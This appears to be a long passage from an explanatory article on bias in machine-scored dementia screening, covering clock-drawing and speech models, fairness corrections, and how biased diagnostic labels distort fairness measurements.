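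sensitivity − false positive rate ≤ (flag-rate gap + error-rate gap) / difference in prevalence

where the error-rate gap is the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. In the running example, a test with a sensitivity of 84% and a false positive rate of 16% in both groups has a difference of 68 points on the left. It therefore needs a flag-rate gap of at least 0.68 × 10 = 6.8 points, which is exactly what it has, at 29.6% and 22.8%.

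That is a small drawback. But if 60% of people with little schooling and 10% of the others were labelled impaired because of bias, an equally accurate test would need a gap of 34 points. Forcing the gap below that would make the test worse at predicting the labels, which might be desirable if the labels were wrong. The theorem applies in the same way whether the groups' labels differ because of illness or because of mistakes in labelling.

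Even the equalized odds version can hide how severe a person's dementia is. Petersen and colleagues point out that people with the same diagnosis can differ in how ill they are. If people with little schooling were diagnosed later, their dementia would be more severe on average. To make the groups look alike, the encoder would have to give a severe case in one group the same numbers as a milder case in the other. A clinic can equalise the error rates without losing this information about severity by adjusting its cut-offs.

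An encoder may also need a person's schooling as an input in order to hide it. In the running example, people with little schooling lose a point through lack of practice. To make people with the same label look alike, the encoder has to add that point back, as a norm does. The encoder of Madras and colleagues can take the protected attribute as an input for this purpose. An encoder given only the drawing has to estimate who had little schooling, or hide the difference by discarding much of the score.

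### Would it help with clock drawings?

Removing information about schooling or race from a model's representation can improve accuracy only if the training data contain a bias that is absent where the model will be used. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that if the two sets of data are alike, removal either has no effect or makes the predictions worse. A well-trained ordinary model already doesn't use group information that doesn't help to predict the label, and removing information that does help makes the model less accurate.

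They tested removing group information from models trained on X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, with 660 training runs. When the training and test data were alike, removal never clearly improved accuracy for either group. They then biased one group's training data by dropping examples, altering the images or changing the labels, and tested the models on unaltered data. Removal helped mainly when the images had been altered, and only if they clearly revealed the group. It did little when dropped examples had skewed the disease rates or when labels were wrong. Where the group was hard to recognise, removal made the models substantially less accurate for both groups, probably because it also discarded signs of disease.

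Clock drawings resemble the favourable case in one way, since lack of practice changes how a healthy person's drawing looks. But drawings probably don't reveal schooling clearly enough, and the labels may be biased too. An adversary trained on the Florida data would also have had only about 25 people with little schooling to learn from. When a clinic already knows a patient's schooling, separate cut-offs are simpler, and Cerrato and colleagues note that adjusting a model's outputs in this way is provably optimal where the rules allow it.

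## Do other machine-scored tests show the same gaps?

Other machine-scored tests also perform differently across groups, but they do not always disadvantage the groups that score low on clock drawings. Scores on a commercial test that combines clock drawing with word recall still differed by race and schooling. In speech tests, the clearest gaps were by age, language and sex. Few of these studies included enough people with little schooling to measure how often a test wrongly flags them.

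### The Digital Clock and Recall

The Digital Clock and Recall, a tablet test made by Linus Health, has a maximum score of 5. A person earns one point for each of three words they recall. Software rates the two clock drawings from 0 to 100. A rating below 60 earns no points, 60 to 74 earns one, and 75 or above earns two. A total of 4 or 5 counts as normal, 2 or 3 as borderline, and 0 or 1 as a sign of impairment. Someone who recalls all three words but gets a clock rating below 60 scores 3, which is borderline.

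In *Digital Clock and Recall is superior to the Mini-Mental State Examination*, Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues (2024) compared the two tests in 706 people from Bio-Hermes-001. The participants averaged 15.4 years of schooling, and 85% were White, 12% Black and 9% Hispanic. The researchers trained models to separate impaired from unimpaired people, using labels built from other tests. The AUROC was 0.70 with the Digital Clock and Recall and 0.63 with the MMSE. The Digital Clock and Recall had higher sensitivity (67% compared with 57%) but lower specificity (61% compared with 69%).

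To compare bias, the researchers put both tests on a common scale and drew 100 people at random from each of two groups, such as Hispanic and non-Hispanic participants. They used a regression to adjust for age, sex, the other group characteristics and whether each person was labelled impaired. They counted the remaining difference between the groups as bias and repeated the procedure 5,000 times.

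| Characteristic | Difference between the two tests' bias | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic ethnicity | 0.44 | 0.12 to 0.75 |
| Race | 0.06 | −0.25 to 0.35 |
| Education | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.02 |

Hispanic ethnicity affected MMSE scores more than Digital Clock and Recall scores. The other two rows show no measurable difference between the tests. After adjustment, race differences remained statistically significant in the Digital Clock and Recall score (p < 0.05) but not in the MMSE (p = 0.09). Jannati and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the newer test is more biased, because the two results could easily differ by chance.

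The education row is less precise than it looks, because the regression used years of schooling and the figures therefore appear to be per year. Over a ten-year difference in schooling, the interval would run from −0.4 to 0.2, so the tests could differ sizeably in either direction.

Jannati and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their test has "less demographic bias" than the MMSE. The evidence supports this only for ethnicity, and even that result depends on the method, since neither test's scores differed significantly by ethnicity in a separate regression. Only about 66 participants were Hispanic, and the study's main language was English. The title of a later abstract on the same 706 people, Toro-Serey, Jannati and colleagues' *The Digital Clock and Recall is More Equitable and Less Biased* (2025), limits the claim to ethnicity. Another paper on the product, *Digital Clock and Recall*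 (2024), suggests more broadly that the test could be relatively free of cultural and socio-economic bias.

The study can't support that suggestion for people with little schooling, because it included very few of them. Its "low education" group was everyone with less than 15 years of schooling, including people with two years of college. The low-education group in *FaIRClocks* had at most eight years, which is 2.7 standard deviations below the average for this study's 706 participants. If their schooling roughly followed a bell curve, only a handful had that little.

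The comparison by race has a similar weakness, because Jannati and colleagues combined Black, Asian and other participants into a single "non-White" group of about 105 people. They also compared average scores without reporting sensitivity or false positive rates for each group, and false positive rates can differ widely between groups even when average scores differ only modestly.

### The same clock test in Delhi and Chennai

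The best independent evidence on schooling comes from India. Jagannathan, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Digital clock assessment in South Asian setting*, gave the clock part of the product to 303 adults aged 50 and over in Delhi and Chennai. None of the researchers worked for Linus Health. The participants also took the Mini-Cog, a paper test that involves remembering three words and drawing a clock.

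| Schooling | People | Median clock rating | Middle half of ratings | Impaired on the Mini-Cog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to high school | 23 | 19 | 8 to 37 | 26% |
| College | 197 | 44 | 19 to 60 | 18% |
| Graduate | 83 | 59 | 35 to 76 | 11% |

With the usual American cut-off of 60, more than half of the graduates would get no points for their clocks, as would more than three-quarters of the people who had not gone beyond high school. In the full Digital Clock and Recall, anyone with no clock points would have a borderline result or worse, however many words they remembered.

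Jagannathan and colleagues found that a cut-off of about 38 worked best in their sample, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 64%. This would flag far fewer people overall, but more than three-quarters of the least-schooled group would still fall below it, compared with somewhat more than a quarter of the graduates. A cut-off that suits a country on average can therefore still be wrong for its people with little schooling.

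Part of the gap is probably because people with less schooling are more often actually impaired, but the Mini-Cog classified only 26% of the least-schooled group as impaired. The Mini-Cog is a weak standard, because it also includes clock drawing and schooling can affect its results. The least-schooled group had only 23 people, and "up to high school" may include people with very different amounts of education.

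The software's separate measures give some idea of where the gap comes from. Motor skill scores on the command clock were almost the same at every level of schooling, with medians of 55.5, 56.1 and 56.2. Information processing scores, which reflect pauses and thinking time, rose from 39 in the least-schooled group to 61 among graduates. Spatial reasoning scores, which include the placement of the numbers and hands, rose from 24 to 61.

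In this sample, people with less schooling seem to have handled the pen about as well as everyone else. They had more trouble planning and laying out the clock, perhaps because they had less experience with clocks or tests. A developer couldn't make the test fairer by keeping only the motor scores, because those scores were not significantly related to impairment on the Mini-Cog.

The tablet may help people who are uneasy about drawing. On the paper Mini-Cog, 47 of the 303 participants declined to draw the clock or couldn't complete it, while fewer than 1% of the tablet tests were unusable. At the Amsterdam clinic, most patients without schooling had no clock drawing. Jagannathan and colleagues don't report refusals by schooling, so it is unclear whether a tablet would help those patients.

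*Performance of Older Adults on the Digital Clock and Recall Test* (Hammers, Schulman and colleagues, 2025) had a more varied American sample. It followed up 114 patients at seven primary care clinics in Indiana after the test had flagged them. More than a third were Black, and about 40% had no more than a high-school education. On the MoCA, 72% scored below 26.

This agreement is weak evidence that the flags were right, because the MoCA also flags many healthy people, especially Black people. The study also can't show whether error rates differ between groups, because patients with normal results did not take the MoCA. The severity of the flagged results did not differ significantly by race or education, but that comparison leaves out everyone with a normal result. Several of the researchers worked for Linus Health.

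### Correcting speech models

Speech tests involve no drawing, but schooling can still affect vocabulary and grammar. *The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting bias in models that classify recordings of up to 30 seconds. The data came from 2,058 speakers: 1,140 healthy people, 268 with MCI and 650 with Alzheimer's disease.

They used two models. SpeechCARE has one network for the sound of the voice and another for a transcript, and adjusts the weight of each for every speaker. The other model is an adapted version of Whisper, a speech-recognition network trained on 680,000 hours of recordings, and it combines sound and words in the same proportion for everyone.

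The researchers tried reweighting, adversarial training, recalibrating the models' predicted probabilities and setting a separate cut-off for each group. They also tried oversampling, which adds altered or artificial recordings for groups with few examples or poor results. One method shifts a recording in time, another gives the words a different speaker's voice, and a third uses a language model to write new text for a speech synthesiser.

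The main measure is called the true positive rate, which normally means sensitivity. Here it means the share of people the model classifies correctly, averaged across three groups: healthy people, people with MCI and people with Alzheimer's disease. Guessing would give 33%. A low value can mean missed illness, false positives or confusion between MCI and Alzheimer's disease.

Before correction, this rate was about 46% for speakers over 80 in both models, compared with roughly 77% to 83% for younger speakers. The corrections raised the rate for speakers over 80 by different amounts.

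| Correction | SpeechCARE | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 46% |
| Best oversampling method | 50% | 50% |
| Reweighting by age | 59% | 55% |
| Best overall configuration | 61% | 58% |

For SpeechCARE, voice conversion combined with reweighting by age worked best, but the youngest group's rate was then 77%, leaving a gap of about 16 points. For Whisper, reweighting by language alone worked best. Adjusting Whisper's outputs raised the rate for speakers over 80 to 59%, but the gap narrowed partly because the youngest group's rate fell to 68%.

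Oversampling had a larger effect on MCI, though the evidence is very limited. Among speakers over 80, SpeechCARE's rate of correct MCI classifications rose from 12.2% to 32.2%, and Whisper's from 14.4% to 28.9%. All four percentages are consistent with results from 18 people averaged over five training runs. If so, SpeechCARE went from classifying about two people correctly to about six.

The way voices were paired may have limited how well voice conversion worked. Haghbin and colleagues matched speakers who differed as much as possible on three voice features, chosen because they were strongly related to MMSE scores. This would tend to pair healthy speakers with impaired ones. A converted recording could then combine an impaired person's words and diagnosis with a healthy person's voice, unless the researchers paired only people with the same diagnosis, which the paper does not mention.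 That would also help explain why SpeechCARE relied much more on words after this correction, with their weight rising from 53% to 77%.

Adversarial training barely changed the main gaps. It did lead SpeechCARE to rely slightly more on the sound of the voice than on the words, perhaps because the words revealed more about the speaker's age and language.

### Better results can come with wider gaps

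Haghbin and colleagues say that reweighting most consistently improved equality of opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups. In their figures, however, reweighting often raised these rates without making them more equal.

| Groups and model | Before | After | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, SpeechCARE | 57.7%, 57.2% | 72.0%, 62.1% | 0.5 points | 9.9 points |
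| Women and men, Whisper | 60.2%, 60.4% | 67.1%, 62.3% | 0.2 points | 4.8 points |
| English and Spanish, SpeechCARE | 57.0%, 44.5% | 66.0%, 43.2% | 12.5 points | 22.8 points |
| English and Spanish, Whisper | 62.3%, 47.9% | 67.5%, 53.6% | 14.4 points | 13.9 points |

(The first two rows show the effect of reweighting, and the last two that of each model's best overall configuration.)

Women and men had almost equal rates before reweighting. Reweighting helped both groups but helped women more, which created a gap. For SpeechCARE, the configuration that worked best for age nearly doubled the gap between English and Spanish speakers. A developer who cares mainly about the worst-off group might still accept the changes for women and men, since neither group did worse. SpeechCARE's wider language gap is harder to defend because Spanish speakers gained nothing.

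One possible reason for the general improvement is that reweighting made the models predict MCI more often. People with MCI are 13% of the speakers but count for a third of the average rate, so finding more of them would raise that average considerably in every group.

The published margins of error come from training each model five times with different random starting points and testing it on the same 412 people, 79 of them Spanish speakers. They measure how much the results vary between training runs, but not how much they would vary with other speakers, so they aren't enough to tell how reliable these changes are.

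### Schooling, race and language in the speech data

The education gap was the opposite of the one in clock drawing. People with graduate degrees had the lowest true positive rate, 46% in SpeechCARE and 44% in Whisper. Reweighting raised these figures to 53% and 49%. In its best configuration, SpeechCARE reached 62% for this group, close to the 63% to 68% for other levels of schooling. Whisper reached only 51%, compared with 64% to 66% for the other levels.

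This is poor evidence that speech tests favour people with little schooling. Haghbin and colleagues suggest that the models did badly for people with graduate degrees because the data included few such people. More seriously, education was missing for 35% of the speakers, and the researchers filled the gaps with values predicted from age, gender and language. Two speakers who matched on all three would get much the same predicted education, even if one had left school at 12 and the other had a doctorate. Some of the apparent differences by education may therefore be differences by age or language.

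Race was recorded for only about 8% of speakers in the largest of these speech studies, and the study has no results by race. It therefore can't show whether there is a racial gap, which is the main question raised by the American research on the MoCA.

In the language results, a flaw in the data looked like excellent performance. Every Mandarin recording was labeled "MCI", so the models learned to predict MCI for any Mandarin speech. Those predictions were nearly always correct on these data, but the models would also have flagged a healthy Mandarin speaker. Reweighting could not correct this, because the data included no healthy Mandarin speakers to give more weight.

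Haghbin and colleagues then retrained the models on a separate dataset of 87 Mandarin speakers, some healthy and some with MCI. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, was about 83% for both models. The test set had only 19 people, and the margins of error were 10 to 11 points, but the models could at least distinguish the two groups after training on examples of both.

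Spanish speakers had a different disadvantage. In more than 90% of their recordings, they read sentences aloud, whereas many English speakers described a picture. Reading aloud gives a person less chance to lose track of a thought or struggle for a word. The automatic transcripts were also worse in Spanish, with about 35 errors per 100 words compared with 13 in English. The lower rate for Spanish speakers may therefore be due more to how researchers collected and transcribed the speech than to the speakers themselves.

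### Healthy women flagged more often

A second speech study, *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues, 2026), examined the representation itself, using recordings of 229 people describing a picture. Each recording was turned into numbers with Wav2Vec 2.0, a network trained on 960 hours of speech, and classifiers were trained to detect impairment from those numbers. The best classifier had a balanced accuracy of about 81%, well above that of older sound measures.

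The researchers then looked at errors by gender, first with all the speakers and then with more balanced samples.

| Speakers used | Healthy women flagged | Healthy men flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32% | 14% |
| Equal numbers impaired and unimpaired | 28% | 15% |
| Also equal numbers of women and men | 27% | 14% |

Balancing the data reduced the gap from 18 points to 13. In the fully balanced sample, the healthy women averaged 29.4 on the MMSE and the healthy men 28.9, so the women were not closer to impairment by the study's own standard.

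Gulzar and colleagues attribute the gap to the representation, because the AUROC was also lower for women (0.77 compared with 0.82). But AUROC can also depend on how severe the impairment is, and 14 of the 39 impaired men in the balanced sample were in the severe category, compared with 5 of the 39 impaired women. Severe impairment is easier to detect, which could account for the higher AUROC among men. The difference in severity doesn't directly explain why the classifier flagged more healthy women.

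The study also reports a lower AUROC for people aged 65 and under than for older people (0.75 vs 0.83), but in the fully balanced sample, sensitivity and specificity were almost identical in the two age groups. All these comparisons use small numbers of people, with only about 12 healthy women in each test split of the balanced sample. The researchers did not analyse race or education.

Some newer systems use far more information than a drawing or a short recording. *AD-CARE* (Hou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from cognitive tests, brain scans and other clinical data. Across 10,303 cases, its performance varied 21% to 68% less between racial groups than that of the comparison methods, depending on the measure. This is encouraging, but the agent is a diagnostic aid for specialists, and its fairness analysis covered race and age.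 Average schooling in two of the main American cohorts was about 16 years, so the study provides little evidence about people who left school early.

### What US regulators require

US rules on these tools barely cover schooling. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places computerised cognitive assessment aids in Class II, its middle category of risk. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, makers must fully describe the hardware and software, but makers of most aids don't have to notify the FDA before sale. The exemption doesn't cover aids that are meant to assess specific diseases and rely on visual cues, sound or use of the hand. The FDA's definition of these devices refers to comparing a person with "age-normal adults" and mentions neither schooling nor race. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to the health programmes that use the tools.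 Under the 2024 rule, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, these programmes must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability when using them. According to the *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet*, they must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that take these characteristics, which don't include education, as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The duty to identify tools would cover a classifier like those in *FaIRClocks*, which takes race, sex and age as inputs. It might not cover a model that uses only the drawing, though the ban on discrimination would still apply. A court has struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, as IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) reports, but the Section 1557 regulations were still in the eCFR in July 2026.

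## What can a correction achieve when the labels are biased?

Most of the labels used to train clock-drawing models are test results, so they can be wrong more often for people with little schooling. Labels are biased when their errors are more common, or run in a different direction, in one group than in another. Correcting a model against biased labels can make it match those labels equally well in every group while it still flags healthy people with little schooling too often. To make the model better at identifying who is actually impaired, a developer needs information from outside the data about how the labels err.

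### Checking fairness against wrong labels

Suppose that 100 people have little schooling and 20 of them are truly impaired. An MMSE cut-off correctly labels those 20 as impaired, but it also mislabels 24 of the 80 healthy people because those 24 score low through lack of practice. Another 900 people have more schooling. Of these, 90 are impaired, and all 900 are labelled correctly. One model reproduces every label, while another identifies exactly the people who are truly impaired. The table compares the two models on the 100 people with little schooling.

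| | Model that copies the labels | Model that finds the truth |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 44 | 20 |
| Sensitivity measured against the labels | 100% | 45% |
| False positive rate measured against the labels | 0% | 0% |
| True sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| True false positive rate | 30% | 0% |

Among people with more schooling, both models make no errors by either standard. The copying model therefore satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels, even though it wrongly flags 30% of healthy people with little schooling. The accurate model misses equalized odds by 55 points because it flags only 20 of the 44 people with little schooling who are labelled impaired. A developer who relied on the labels would choose the copying model as both more accurate and fairer.

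Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, derive the size of the hidden gap. Let e be the share of healthy people in a group whom the labels call impaired. For a model that meets equalized odds on the labels, the gap in the true false positive rate is

gap = (measured sensitivity − measured false positive rate) × difference in e

The copying model has a hidden gap of 100% × 0.3, or 30 points. A model with a measured sensitivity of 80% and a measured false positive rate of 20% in both groups would have a hidden gap of 18 points. The gap is larger for models that fit the biased labels better.

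This formula assumes that a model's answers carry no information about the truth beyond the label. That assumption holds for the copying model but not for the accurate one. The matching formula for sensitivity gives 45% for the accurate model, whose true sensitivity is 100%.

Closing an apparent gap can also do harm. Suppose a test has a true sensitivity of 84% and a true false positive rate of 16% in both groups, and the label errors are unrelated to the drawings. Among people with little schooling, it flags about 17 of the 20 who are impaired and 4 of the 24 who are healthy but labelled impaired. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 47% (21 of 44). If the scores of impaired and healthy people follow bell curves two standard deviations apart, raising measured sensitivity to 84% would mean flagging about 71% of the healthy people in this group.

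Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in census data on income. They changed 30% of the women's labels at random and then required equal sensitivity for women and men. The false positive rate rose from 53% to 78% for women and from 47% to 84% for men, whose labels were correct.

When a model that outlines structures in images is checked against biased labels, the measured gap between groups can be too large or too small. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) reports that the ratio between age groups on a fairness measure was 0.87 against better labels and 0.82 against biased ones, so the biased labels exaggerated the gap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports the opposite error for photographs of faces. As the researchers corrupted more labels, the measured gap fell from 11.4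 to 10.0 points while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0.

Labels made by a machine can also distort measurements of a model's accuracy and of the gaps between groups. In *False Confidence* (2026), a model for outlining neck bones scored about 0.97 out of 1 against another model's labels but 0.89 against experts' labels. The two models had learned partly from the same data and so made similar mistakes. The gap between age groups shrank with the machine's labels, but the scores also varied much less from image to image, which made the smaller gap look statistically significant. The same could happen with the 2022 NHATS clocks, because a network scored most of them.

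### What reweighting does with wrong labels

Reweighting gives each example a weight that depends only on its group and label. In the worked example, 134 of the 1,000 people are labelled impaired, so the weights bring the share labelled impaired to 13.4% in both groups.

| People with little schooling | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired, labelled impaired | 20 | 0.30 | 6.1 |
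| Healthy, labelled impaired | 24 | 0.30 | 7.3 |
| Healthy, labelled unimpaired | 56 | 1.55 | 86.6 |

The 20 correct labels and the 24 wrong ones get the same weight. More than half of the "impaired" examples are still healthy people, so the weighting does not help the model distinguish lack of practice from illness.

Reweighting does change whom the model flags. Suppose that the label errors strike healthy people at random and the model flags anyone whose predicted chance of an "impaired" label is above 50%. With plenty of data and schooling group as an input, it would start to flag people at these true risks of impairment:

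| | Little schooling | More schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Before reweighting | 29% | 50% |
| After reweighting | 76% | 42% |

Before reweighting, someone with little schooling and a true risk of 29% has an even chance of being labelled impaired (0.29 + 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.50). Reweighting multiplies the predicted odds by 0.20 for people with little schooling and by 1.39 for people with more. As a result, the model flags a person with more schooling and a 45% risk but not a person with little schooling and a 60% risk.

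This overcorrection has two causes. The weights are set for an impairment rate of 13.4%, but the true rate in the group is 20%. They also divide everyone's odds by the same factor, although the wrong labels had inflated the odds of healthy people far more than those of ill people.

Collecting more data with the same labels may not help either. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared removing members of a disadvantaged group from the training data with relabelling some of the group's positive examples as negative. Relabelling reduced fairness considerably more. When a fifth of the group's positive labels were flipped, a model trained without the group had higher sensitivity for its members than one trained with the flipped labels.

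That would be a poor solution for clock drawings, because the model would score drawings by people with little practice by the standards of people with more. But the result is a reason not to recruit hundreds more people with little schooling and label them with the MMSE.

### How the labels in use can be wrong

**Screening scores.** An MMSE or MoCA cut-off is the easiest label to obtain, but schooling directly affects the scores. *Clock Drawing Test Performance in Rural Vietnam* (Yazawa, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier Vietnamese studies in which the usual MMSE cut-off of 23 labelled too many people with little or no schooling as impaired. Yazawa, Pham and colleagues used that cut-off to check the clock test in 1,073 adults aged 55 to 65. The AUROC was 0.52 for the 93 people who had not finished primary school and 0.63 to 0.67 for the others.

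An AUROC of 0.52 makes the clock test look useless for the least-schooled group, but wrong labels lower the AUROC of any test. If healthy people are mislabelled at random and no ill people are missed,

measured AUROC = s × true AUROC + (1 − s) × 0.5

where s is the share of people labelled impaired who really are. In the worked example s is 20/44, so a test with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have one of 0.64. In Vietnam, s may have been lower still, since dementia is uncommon at 55 to 65. Yazawa and colleagues also tried MMSE cut-offs of 21 and 22, but across the whole sample the two tests agreed no better. With only 93 people in the group, the low figure could be due to the clock test, the MMSE or chance.

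**Z-scores from norms.** The attention and memory labels in *FaIRClocks* were z-scores below −1. On a bell curve, 16% of healthy people score that low on any one measure, so the label is wrong for some people even when the norms are right. The average memory score in the study was −1.02, so close to the cut-off that slightly different norms would have changed many labels. The preprint describes the scores as population z-scores without specifying whether the norms accounted for schooling. If they did not, the labels include the full effect of schooling on the scores. Labels based on norms that account for schooling would still depend on the quality of the healthy sample used to set those norms.

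To compare the Digital Clock and Recall with the MMSE, Jannati and colleagues labelled people using a fixed rule that adjusted test scores only for age. A person counted as impaired if they scored at least one standard deviation worse than average for their age on a word-learning test or on a timed test of joining numbers and letters, or if someone who knew them reported enough trouble with everyday activities. The two tests alone could mislabel up to 29% of healthy people if the scores were independent (1 − 0.84²), and fewer if low scores on the two tend to occur together.

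The resulting unimpaired group was 91% White and the impaired group 79% White. Judging by the group sizes, the rule labelled about half of the White participants and about 72% of the others as impaired. Some of this difference may be real, but because the rule ignores schooling and race, its labels also include any bias in the two tests. The study's bias analysis adjusted for this label, so it would have treated such bias as illness.

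Schooling seems to have mattered less than race in this sample. A model given only age, sex and years of education predicted the labels no better than guessing (AUROC 0.48). But most participants had been to college, so this doesn't show that the rule would be safe for people who left school early.

When making a diagnosis, a clinician can take a person's background into account, which no fixed cut-off does. But clinicians often see the score of the test that researchers later want to evaluate, as they did at the Amsterdam clinic, so the diagnosis partly reflects that score. Jannati and colleagues made their own rule because the official diagnoses in Bio-Hermes-001 had used the MMSE. If a low MMSE score led to a wrong diagnosis in someone with little schooling, a model that made the same mistake would be counted as correct.

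Medical records mostly err in the other direction, by missing people who are ill. Gianattasio and colleagues compared Medicare records with a survey algorithm. Among people the algorithm classified as having dementia, the share with a diagnosis in their records ranged from 36% in the Pacific states to 60% in Alabama and its neighbours. People educated beyond high school had fewer missed cases and fewer wrong diagnoses. Hispanic people without dementia were more likely than others to have a diagnosis in their records, though the algorithm may be wrong for some of these people.

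When doctors miss cases, a model that correctly flags them appears to give false alarms. If 20 people are ill but only 10 have a recorded diagnosis, a model that flags exactly those 20 will appear to have a positive predictive value of 50%. A developer who then makes the model stricter will make it miss people whom doctors also missed.

### Methods for recovering the truth

Several methods estimate the true labels from the biased ones. Each uses an assumption in place of the missing information, so its usefulness for clock drawings depends on whether that assumption is plausible.

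Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness criterion chosen in advance, and that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. If the criterion is equal rates, it follows that

true odds = labelled odds × k

with one value of k for each group. Their method trains a classifier, compares each group's flag rate with the overall rate, adjusts the weights and trains again, repeating this until the rates match.

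They tested it on images of handwritten digits after changing 20% of the training labels to "2". Accuracy on the true labels was 88.2% without correction and 96.2% with it, close to the 97.9% of a classifier trained on correct labels. But the researchers had given the method the true proportion of 2s (10%), and the true proportion of people with dementia is harder to establish.

They also used five standard datasets, including the COMPAS data on reoffending. On COMPAS, the gap in flag rates almost disappeared, while the error rate rose from 31% to 35%. The error rate is the share of predictions that differ from the recorded labels, so the extra errors could be real mistakes or corrections of wrong labels.

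Both assumptions are wrong in the worked example. The groups' true rates of impairment are 20% and 10%, not equal. No single k fits, because the wrong labels multiply the odds of impairment by 44 for someone with a 1% risk but by only 1.5 for someone with a 90% risk.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked when training a classifier on biased labels under a fairness constraint would still produce the best classifier for the true labels. They call the favourable outcome "positive", which here means "unimpaired". In their model of label bias, some people in the disadvantaged group whose true label is positive are randomly labelled negative.

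They prove that equal opportunity can recover the best classifier but equalized odds can't. Equal opportunity, in their sense, requires the model to pass the same share of people labelled unimpaired in each group. In the worked example, the 56 people with little schooling who have this label are all healthy. If the errors are random, these people are also typical of healthy people in their group, so the false positive rate measured on them is right. Equalized odds also requires equal sensitivity, which the 24 wrong labels distort, so it rules out the model that classifies people correctly.

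The effect of equal opportunity therefore depends on which label is coded as the favourable outcome. *FaIRClocks* coded "impaired" as favourable. A developer who applied equal opportunity with that coding would equalise sensitivity, which is the one rate that is unreliable here.

The proof also requires the disadvantaged group to be small enough and the labels not too noisy:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

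Here r is the group's share of the data, η is how often the best classifier is wrong, and ν is the share of favourable labels flipped. In the Florida data r is 0.04, and with η = 0.25 and ν = 0.3 the left side is 0.48, so this condition is easy to meet.

The other assumptions are harder to accept. The best classifier must call the same share of each group impaired, with the same error rate, and the data must be unlimited. In the model, everyone also has one of two true risks, such as 10% or 90%, but early cognitive decline produces many people in between, and for them the exact cut-off matters. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data, but only if the most accurate classifier is fair and meets a robustness condition. When dementia is more common in one group, the most accurate classifier usually has unequal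 error rates.

Blum and Stangl also prove that reweighting works in their model when wrong labels are the only problem. It can fail when some people are also missing from the data. Suppose a clinic serves 800 people from one group, 200 of them unimpaired. Of the impaired people, 400 never enter the data, and the test labels 100 of the unimpaired people as impaired. The data then contain 400 people, 100 of them labeled "unimpaired". This is a quarter, as in the original group, so reweighting changes nothing even though half of the unimpaired people have the wrong label. The Florida data could have both problems, since nurses referred only patients who had failed a screen.

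If the error rates are known, a more direct method is to change the training error so that the wrong labels cancel out on average. Wang and colleagues adapt an existing correction that does this. With e = 0.3 and no missed cases, each person labelled unimpaired counts 1.43 times as a healthy example and −0.43 times as an impaired one. In the worked example, the 56 people labelled unimpaired count as 80 healthy people and subtract 24 from the 44 labelled impaired, leaving 20. The method gets the totals right without identifying which 24 labels are wrong, but only if the 30% error rate is correct and the errors are random within the group.

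### Why the data can't reveal the error rates

The biased data show only that 44 of the 100 people are labelled impaired. That could be because 20 are ill and the MMSE mislabels 30% of the 80 healthy people, or because 44 are ill and the MMSE is never wrong.

Knowing the true number of ill people would not settle the matter. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, prove that even with this number and random errors, the labels generally don't determine the best classifier. The only exception is when there are two classes and they are equally common. Here are two possibilities for the worked example, both with 20 ill people and 44 labelled impaired:

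| Healthy people labelled impaired | Ill people labelled unimpaired | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 65% |
| 35% | 20% | 57.5% |

The cut-off is the chance of an "impaired" label at which a person's true risk reaches 50%. A model trained on the labels can estimate the chance of that label for each drawing, but it cannot determine from them whether the cut-off should be 65% or 57.5%. If half the group were ill, the cut-off would be the same in both cases.

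If only healthy people ever drew a certain kind of clock, the share of the people who drew it that were labelled impaired would give e. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) relies on such anchor points, which are cases whose true class is certain.

Clock drawings are unlikely to provide good ones, because some people with dementia, especially those with more schooling, still draw a normal clock. Healthy people with little schooling who draw a perfect clock are also probably better at tests than others in their group, so the MMSE would mislabel them less often and the estimate of e would be too low.

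That is an example of errors that depend on a person's features, which are harder to correct than random ones. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) notes that such error rates can't be identified from noisy labels without a further assumption. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, similarly conclude that learning from such labels requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

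Several imperfect labels for each person can help. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) puts the minimum at 2C − 1 labels per person for C classes, which is three for "impaired" and "unimpaired". Counting the unknowns also gives three. One test has three unknowns (how many people are ill, how many healthy people it mislabels and how many ill people it misses) but supplies only one number. Three tests have seven unknowns, and their eight possible combinations of results supply seven independent numbers.

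This works only if the tests' errors are independent. But the MMSE, the MoCA and a word list would all tend to mislabel the same healthy people with little schooling as impaired, and the analysis would count the tests' agreement as evidence of illness.

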